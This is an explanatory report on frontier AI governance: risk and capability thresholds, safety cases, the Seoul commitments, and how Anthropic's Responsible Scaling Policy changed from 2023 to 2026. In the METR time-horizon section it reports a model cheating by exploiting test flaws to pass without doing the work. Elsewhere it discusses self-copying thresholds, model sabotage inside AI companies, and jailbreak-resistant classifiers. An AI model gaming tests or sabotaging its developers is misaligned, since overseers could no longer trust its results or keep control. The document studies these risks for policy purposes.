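# Safety cases, public risk reports and capability thresholds in the governance of frontier AI

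## How thresholds, safety cases and public reports are meant to restrain developers

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The abilities that make a model useful to a chemist or a programmer are largely the same ones that could help someone make a nerve agent or break into a power company, and some researchers also worry that a future model could escape its developer's control. Companies and governments have therefore tried to write rules for when work on a model should stop or continue only with protections in place. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that much of the danger could depend on a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run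 or release a finished model.

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and most of its large competitors followed. Legislators in the European Union and some US states have since turned parts of these policies into legal duties. It is still disputed whether publishing a risk assessment can substitute for an enforceable limit.

### Three decision rules

Suppose a developer fears that its next model could guide someone with no specialist training through making a biological weapon. A threshold requires the developer to stop work if a test shows that ability, unless a stated safeguard is in place. A safety case requires it to stop unless a reviewer accepts an argument that the risk is low enough. Transparency lets it continue but requires it to publish its reasoning.

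A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer must either have specified safeguards in place or halt. One example is the ability to guide a novice through every step of producing a known pathogen. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as filtering out weapons questions, limiting access to vetted laboratories, or securing the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. A red line is stricter than a threshold, though people often call thresholds red lines. It is a limit that the developer declares in advance and will not cross, whatever benefits anyone claims at the time. A red line against releasing a model that can guide novices in producing pathogens would hold even if the same model could speed up vaccine research.

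A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The method comes from older industries such as offshore oil, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among its newer uses. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a case into objectives, evidence, argument and scope. For the weapon-coaching model, the objective might be that novices almost never get working help. The evidence might come from laboratory trials in which novices used the model on harmless stand-in tasks. The argument would explain why people who failed at those tasks would also fail at the real one. The scope might cover the public chat service but not a copy of the model without its filters. The objective has to concern the outcome, so it is not enough to show that a team ran the best available tests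 or followed a standard.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a developer making a safety case for a frontier model typically argues that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that controls would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Developers provide transparency by publishing risk reports and safety roadmaps. A risk report assesses the risks of a developer's models and the measures against them. In this example, it might describe the novice trials and explain why the company went ahead. A safety roadmap lists planned safety work, with goals that outsiders can use to grade progress, such as having storage by June that a criminal gang could not break into. These documents restrain a developer only if readers act on them, for example if employees object, customers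 leave or legislators draft a bill.

### Who can enforce the rule

Debates about these policies often confuse what triggers action with who can enforce it. The trigger can be a fixed threshold or somebody's judgement, and the enforcer can be the developer or somebody else. A safety case can restrain a developer more than a threshold does, even though thresholds sound stricter, because a regulator can reject a safety case, while a company can change a threshold it set for itself.

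A gate is a point at which work must stop until a condition is met or someone gives approval, as when a safety officer must sign off before release. A binding constraint is a limit that someone other than the developer can enforce, as when a regulator can order a model off the market. A gate inside a company is not a binding constraint if the chief executive can overrule the safety officer. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a panel of outside experts grades developers. For a similar reason, the index urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

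Each of the three rules can take a voluntary or a legally binding form:

| Rule | Voluntary form | Legally binding form |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A company promises to halt at a named ability, and may later rewrite the promise | A statute forbids release beyond the line without stated safeguards |
| Safety case | A company's own council reads the argument before release | A regulator must accept the argument before operation begins, as with North Sea oil installations |
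| Transparency | A company posts risk reports by choice | A law penalises a developer that does not publish |

Some arrangements combine rules written by developers with enforcement by the state. Under SB 53, a 2025 California law, large developers write their own frameworks, including the thresholds, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation if they break them. Stelling and colleagues caution, however, that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

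An enforcer also needs to see what the developer is doing. External review is an assessment by outsiders who see material that the public does not, such as a university virologist who reads the unpublished results of the novice trials. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access like an employee's, and could watch those trials and question the staff who ran them. Without either, even a regulator with full power to stop a model would have to rely on the developer to report whether the model had reached the threshold.

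### Computing power, capability and risk

Thresholds also differ in what they measure. A computing-power threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and a US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross such a threshold. But the count is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

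Capability thresholds track the danger more closely but still incompletely, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold is set on expected harm itself, stated as likelihood and severity, and an activity that exceeds it is unacceptable. Older industries have used such thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, operators are usually expected to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

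Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and finally finds the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit.

To illustrate the derivation with invented numbers, suppose that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon and that each has a 0.1 percent chance of success without AI, which gives 0.01 expected successes a year. Suppose also that a regulator will tolerate an increase of at most 0.01. A model that helps all ten groups reaches that limit when it raises each group's chance to 0.2 percent, so the capability threshold belongs at that degree of help. If safeguards shut out nine of the ten groups, the remaining group's chance could rise to 1.1 percent without exceeding the limit. In general, the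 condition is *n* × *s* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) ≤ *T*, where *n* is the number of groups, *s* is the share that gets past the safeguards, *p₀* and *p₁* are each group's chances of success without and with the model, and *T* is the increase in expected successes a year that the regulator tolerates.

The main weakness of this method is that nobody has a reliable count of *n*, the number of groups trying to cause harm. If it is a hundred rather than ten, the risk limit allows the model to give each group only a tenth as much help. The other estimates for AI are also unreliable, and a company that wants to release its model has a strong incentive to make them low. But fixing a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. Measuring harms in a common unit also shows when a developer is strict about cyberattacks and lax about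 weapons for no good reason.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk society should bear. They also criticise companies for asking mostly whether a capability *could* lead to catastrophe and seldom how likely that is, which can make a threshold too low as easily as neglecting a risk can make it too high. Companies have been slow to define risk thresholds. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks, every one got less than 25 percent for defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

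### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment states what a developer will do if a model reaches a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky (2024), who had worked on the idea with the evaluation nonprofit METR, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if it has to.

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example based on a "tripwire" capability, in which a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The example assumes this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model has this capability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract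 the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

For a model with publicly downloadable weights, the check has to come before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody can recall such weights and that users can remove the safeguards.

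Nobody can run the decisive test of whether a model has reached a capability threshold for weapons, because it would involve giving novices the model and seeing whether they produced a weapon. Evaluators mostly set easier tasks, such as questions in biology and chemistry, and reason that a model that does badly on these could not replace an expert adviser. A good score is much weaker evidence that it could, since answering questions is not the same as guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Tests can also underestimate a model if clumsy prompting hides an ability that a skilled user would find, or overestimate it if the model has memorised the answers. Developers can leave a margin for error by acting when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold.

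Much of the appeal of capability thresholds is that people who expect dangerous models next year and people who never expect them can accept the same commitment, since it requires little of the sceptics beyond running the tests. Thresholds also give test designers a definite target and security teams something like a deadline, and they let companies try out procedures that a regulator might later impose.

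According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, voluntary commitments should not be expected to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, so the scheme would eventually need outside auditors and regulation. The primer also describes the scheme as better suited to sudden catastrophes than to harms that build up through many small incidents. Because incomplete enforcement could put careful developers at a disadvantage, early commitments could include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a noncompliant rival is close to building a more capable model. This protects a careful developer from being the only one to stop, but it leaves each company to judge for itself when a rival is close enough.

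### The Seoul commitments and company policies since

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the same voluntary commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral of France, Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. In the extreme, each committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep risks below the thresholds.

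Signatories could define their thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or setting, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. They also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to report publicly on how they carried them out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. The text leaves enforcement to the companies, provides no penalty, and lets them change their approach if they publish their reasons. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

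Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve with published policies as of December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

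Nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy had none of the three.

A published policy can still commit a company to very little. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Most of the policies qualified even steps as serious as pausing development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and left it unclear who had the final say. The low totals deserve some caution, because the criteria follow a risk-management scheme that one of the researchers helped to write, and the scores measure documents rather than conduct. The comparison between companies is harder to dismiss, since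 a developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

As of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). xAI had one, but the institute's reviewers found no procedure there that connected a breached threshold to a deployment decision. They also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did.

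## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2025

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The policy dealt only with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic had revised the policy three times by May 2025, when it first released a model under stricter safeguards.

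### AI Safety Levels

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that set how carefully American laboratories must handle germs. ASL-1 was for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models like Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, which could sometimes produce weapons information that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model belonged at ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. Unlike biosafety levels, which cover existing germs, the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had yet built.

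Each level required safeguards for storing a model as well as for deploying it, because a stolen model can do harm even if its developer never releases it. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to secure its systems well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and that a foreign state could do so only at considerable expense. Before deploying one, it had to have world-class experts spend at least many dozens of hours per topic trying to get serious help with a catastrophe from the finished product, and the experts had to fail.

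Anthropic also wanted warning before a model crossed a threshold. It measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that a model of a given ability would have needed if training methods had never improved. It planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the level at which the danger began. If the danger began at 6 units, the tests would trigger at 1. A model just below 1 unit would not trigger them, but it would be tested again before it passed 4 units, leaving room to stop before 6.

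Anthropic set a numerical threshold for self-copying. It listed five examples of tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as writing a program that spreads across a small test network. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, with a budget of about $1,000 per try, and it reached the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anyone with the task list and the results could have worked out whether Anthropic had to act.

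### From fixed tests to written arguments

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect in October 2024 and removed most of these numbers. Staff now had to write a report arguing that a model was far enough below each threshold, a method Anthropic borrowed partly from safety cases. Anthropic explained in the changelog to version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also considered the science too immature to predict how large a buffer a model needed. Self-copying became a checkpoint that prompted further testing but no longer required ASL-3 safeguards by itself.

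From then on, "ASL" referred to a set of safeguards and no longer to a kind of model. By version 2.2, Anthropic had four thresholds, two for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and two for automated AI research:

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain such a weapon and use it | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft |
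| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had yet to specify |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

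Anthropic applies CBRN-3 by comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers start with no specialist knowledge but have money and up to a year. In footnotes, Anthropic acknowledged that this comparison is hard to make and that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a more detailed list of worrying abilities confidential but planned to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Anthropic had a good reason not to publish the list, but without it outsiders cannot tell exactly where the threshold lies.

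The AI R&D-5 threshold is defined numerically, but the number depends partly on an informal guess. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and early 2024 the computing power used to train frontier models grew 4.2 times a year, and that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8. It guessed that improvements made after the main training run contributed a factor of about 3. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by about 35 a year. Anthropic would treat the threshold as crossed if it observed or projected two years of such growth in a single year, a factor of 35 squared, or roughly 1,000. If the guessed factor were 2 instead of 3, the same rule would put the threshold at about 550.

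### The wording of the pledge

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them before it could follow the safety procedures for their level. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a reply to the British government, called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

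Version 2.0 opened with a different pledge, that Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without "safety and security measures that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this wording. All three versions presented it as what Anthropic had promised in September 2023, but the 2023 pledge was tied to the safety procedures for each level and did not mention acceptable risk. The later wording is harder to hold a company to, although it sounds more absolute. An outsider with enough access could check whether a listed procedure was in place, but checking whether a risk was acceptable would have required a figure for acceptable risk, which Anthropic did not give.

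The later versions also described more ways to avoid a halt. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for some subjects. If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It expected to need these steps rarely. It would still pause the training of any equally capable or stronger model until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

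Anthropic also changed how its Responsible Scaling Policy treated competitors. In 2023 it measured the added risk of its models against a world without other companies' language models, because it did not want a rival's recklessness to excuse its own. It expected to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly scaling up AI, and only in consultation with governments. In version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government for regulation.

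### The activation of ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to need only the ordinary safeguards. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had performed better than earlier models on tasks used as proxies for biological weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to prepare the stricter protections for its next model whether or not tests showed they were needed.

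The test results for Opus 4 were mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports results on two long virology tasks that combined designing genetic sequences with writing laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first and 0.72 on the second, while Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released alongside it, scored 0.55 and 0.635. Several outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

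Other tests gave less cause for concern. Opus 4 did better than human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. The threshold was 27, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed 18, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. No model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. On a virology test with images, Opus 4 exceeded Anthropic's threshold, the experts' average score of 22.1 percent, but so had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company had already released under ASL-2.

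Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but it could not rule this out. Under version 2.2, that was enough to require ASL-3, because the company had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic ruled out any need for ASL-4 and kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

The main change for users was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably defeat a model's defences, because its advisers thought an attacker would need help over many conversations rather than a single fact. It paid outsiders to find such jailbreaks, monitored conversations for any the classifiers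 had missed, and let some vetted organisations apply for exemptions. In a test with simple, plainly harmful requests, the classifiers blocked every harmful answer about biology, but this is weak evidence that they would stop a determined attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that testers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which it had found ways to fix.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that a thief would need either a long time to copy them or unusual bandwidth, which would attract attention. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

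### Why "cannot rule out" requires judgement

A simple threshold rule requires safeguards once a model's real ability reaches the threshold. Anthropic's rule in effect requires them when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, given the evidence, is higher than the people deciding will tolerate. Anthropic described the threshold loosely and did not specify a tolerable probability. Two reviewers could therefore agree that there was a 5 percent chance that Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3 and still disagree about whether that was low enough to rule it out.

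The rule improves on a simple line because it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model is safe, so a developer cannot carry on merely because its tests are inconclusive. But the outcome depends on who decides how much doubt is too much. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Before going ahead with a deployment, they informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy. Anthropic also promised that a third party would review about once a year whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

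Anthropic had treated uncertainty about biological weapons as a reason to act as if a model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it handled similar uncertainty about automated research differently. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, while noting that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of declaring the threshold crossed. In practice the difference may have been small, because AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and a written case about much the same risk.

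### How well can anyone measure a threshold?

Better evidence would leave less to judgement. For CBRN-3, the most direct evidence that can be gathered safely comes from trials in which novices do harmless stand-in laboratory work, some with a model and some without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of this kind, with 153 participants. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. The researchers registered their design in advance, fixed their statistical plan before learning who was in which group, and had independent judges decide who succeeded.

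Of the participants with access to language models, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. These percentages are consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The result is evidence against mid-2025 models being able to turn most novices into competent virologists, but it is much weaker evidence about smaller effects. With only nine successes, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the group without models to about 6 points in favour of the group with them. A 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate. By a standard calculation, a trial would need around 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent.

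Even a trial of that size would not settle whether a model had crossed CBRN-3, because Anthropic never said how large an increase counts as "significantly" helping. The trial was also too slow for the release schedule. Its results on mid-2025 models appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4 and in the same month it was assessing Opus 4.6.

Software tests are easier to repeat, but their results can also be unclear. Anthropic used one task, removing near-duplicate entries from a file, to help rule out that a model could do two to eight hours of software work. The threshold was success in 20 percent of attempts, and Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or about 33 percent. Anthropic then declared the test saturated and no longer useful for ruling out the ability. On a set of 42 harder programming problems, the model solved an average of 16.6, below the threshold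 of half. It is reasonable not to rely on a single task, but an outsider who saw only the first result would have thought that Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold.

The scoring can matter even more than the choice of test. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, based on different ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in a test to pass without doing the work. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

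Suppose a policy required a developer to pause at a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well short of the threshold on the lowest estimate and far past it on the other two. Neither counting all cheating as failure nor counting it all as success is clearly right. Counting it as failure can hide a real ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR has also warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two higher figures are doubtful however it scores cheating. A policy could fix the scoring rule in advance, but only if its drafters foresaw the problem. Anthropic's 2023 instructions for its sample tasks covered refusals, memorised answers and misunderstood questions, but not cheating.

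### The case for fixed lines

The main reason to set a threshold in advance, even one that is hard to measure, is that a company can do so before knowing what obeying it will cost. In September 2023 Anthropic had no ASL-3 model to sell. Once a finished model is waiting for release, every week of delay costs revenue. If the threshold is already written, the company at least has to change it openly to avoid the delay.

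Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the month it released Opus 4. The standard already excluded protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders, including anyone with standing access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that the threats behind CBRN-3 did not warrant protection against them. That may be correct, but the company reached this view shortly before it needed to meet the standard. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written as news of the ASL-3 activation broke, accused the company of weakening its promises.

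Critics could make that accusation because they could compare the new text with an earlier one. This is another argument for fixed lines, since outsiders can more easily see a breach when a promise is specific. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could identify these failures because version 1.0 contained a deadline and a number. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the buffer.

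Outsiders still had to read closely to notice some changes. In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next safety level by the time it built a model at the current one, and replaced it with a broader commitment to reconsider all thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The changelog inside the policy mentions both the old promise and the new commitment, but the summary on Anthropic's website mentions only the new commitment. All the failures of the first year came to light because Anthropic chose to report them, and no outside body could penalise it for any of them.

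The best evidence in favor of fixed capability thresholds in this period is the preparation they prompted. Anthropic had published plans for its ASL-3 classifiers and security controls in October 2024, and it had working versions ready when Opus 4 made them necessary, so it never had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. Engineers could prepare because they knew in outline what ASL-3 required. They had no such description of ASL-4, which version 2.2 of the policy left to a future update. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise.

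## Anthropic's replacement of the pause pledge with reports and a roadmap

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removes the company's promise to stop whenever its safeguards fall behind its models. It requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safety work and a Risk Report every three to six months. The only remaining duty to delay is in an appendix and depends on what competitors are doing. Anthropic had amended the new version four times by July 2026 without restoring the pledge.

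### What Anthropic will do alone and what it asks of everyone

The new policy has four capability thresholds, each with two lists of safeguards. One list contains the measures Anthropic plans and expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The other contains what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally. The table summarises both lists from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

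| What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
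| Replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-funded expert teams, probably with much stronger security |
| Commit sabotage inside an AI company or government that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Describe the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the models will not do this |
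| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Pursue the goals in the roadmap and publish Risk Reports with external review | A strong argument that covers attacks by states, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard itself for the first and third thresholds, but makes no such prediction for the other two. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz infers that it does not expect to meet the standard for those two. Anthropic might therefore go ahead with less than it says safety requires.

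Security is the clearest example. For the second and fourth thresholds, Anthropic recommends roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Sophie Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes this level as protection against state-level attackers stealing model weights. Under the old policy, Anthropic said it would provide this protection, which it called the ASL-4 security standard. Version 3.0 keeps the term ASL for existing protections and sets no future levels.

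At the same time, Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, along with a reference to cyberattacks as a capability under assessment. It also dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold and the written case that went with it. But as Williams and Freund stress, Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

The "strong argument" in the right-hand column is close to a safety case. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument, and says that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, Anthropic judges its own arguments. Mowshowitz objects that a company can always find an argument to convince itself if the release matters enough to it.

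### When competitors' conduct matters

The appendix on competitors covers three situations, only two of which can require a delay. If Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

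"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated research (the last row of the table). A model that could help develop a new biological weapon but could not greatly accelerate research would not trigger either duty.

In the third situation, a competitor has adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

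Mowshowitz points out that the appendix omits the most likely case, a close race against a competitor with worse protections. Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added that the company remains free to pause anyway and would "strongly consider" doing so, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

Anthropic's earlier policy started with strong safeguards and already allowed the company to relax them if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of that starting point, because Anthropic now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

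### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic's main reason for replacing the pause pledge is that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

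An example with invented payoffs shows the problem. Two companies each decide whether to pause. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both continue, they get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused.

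Now suppose a regulator takes *p* points from any company that continues. If B pauses, A gets 4 − *p* by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 − *p* by continuing and 0 by pausing. Pausing is therefore the better choice for both companies when *p* is above 1.

However, the penalty has to apply to both A and B. If only A faces a penalty of 2, A pauses and gets 0 while B continues and gets 4. The old pledge was something like a penalty Anthropic had imposed on itself, since breaking it would have damaged its reputation. The example supports Anthropic's claim that such a pledge can hurt the company that makes it without stopping anyone else.

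Publishing information does not change these payoffs, but it can help if each company pauses on condition that the other does and can react quickly to a breach. Suppose B secretly continues for a share *d* of the planned pause, until A notices and resumes too. B gets 4 for the first part and 1 for the rest, or 1 + 3*d* on average. This is less than the 3 it gets from an honest pause only if *d* is below two thirds. In a six-week pause, A would have to notice in less than four weeks. Risk Reports published every three to six months would usually come too late.

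The result also depends on the assumption that continuing alone is a company's best outcome. If the leading company feared an accident with its own model, continuing alone might be worth only 2. Pausing would then be the best response to a rival that paused, and each company would need only reliable evidence that the other had stopped. Disclosure can therefore do more to bring about a pause among companies that fear their own models than among those that mainly fear losing.

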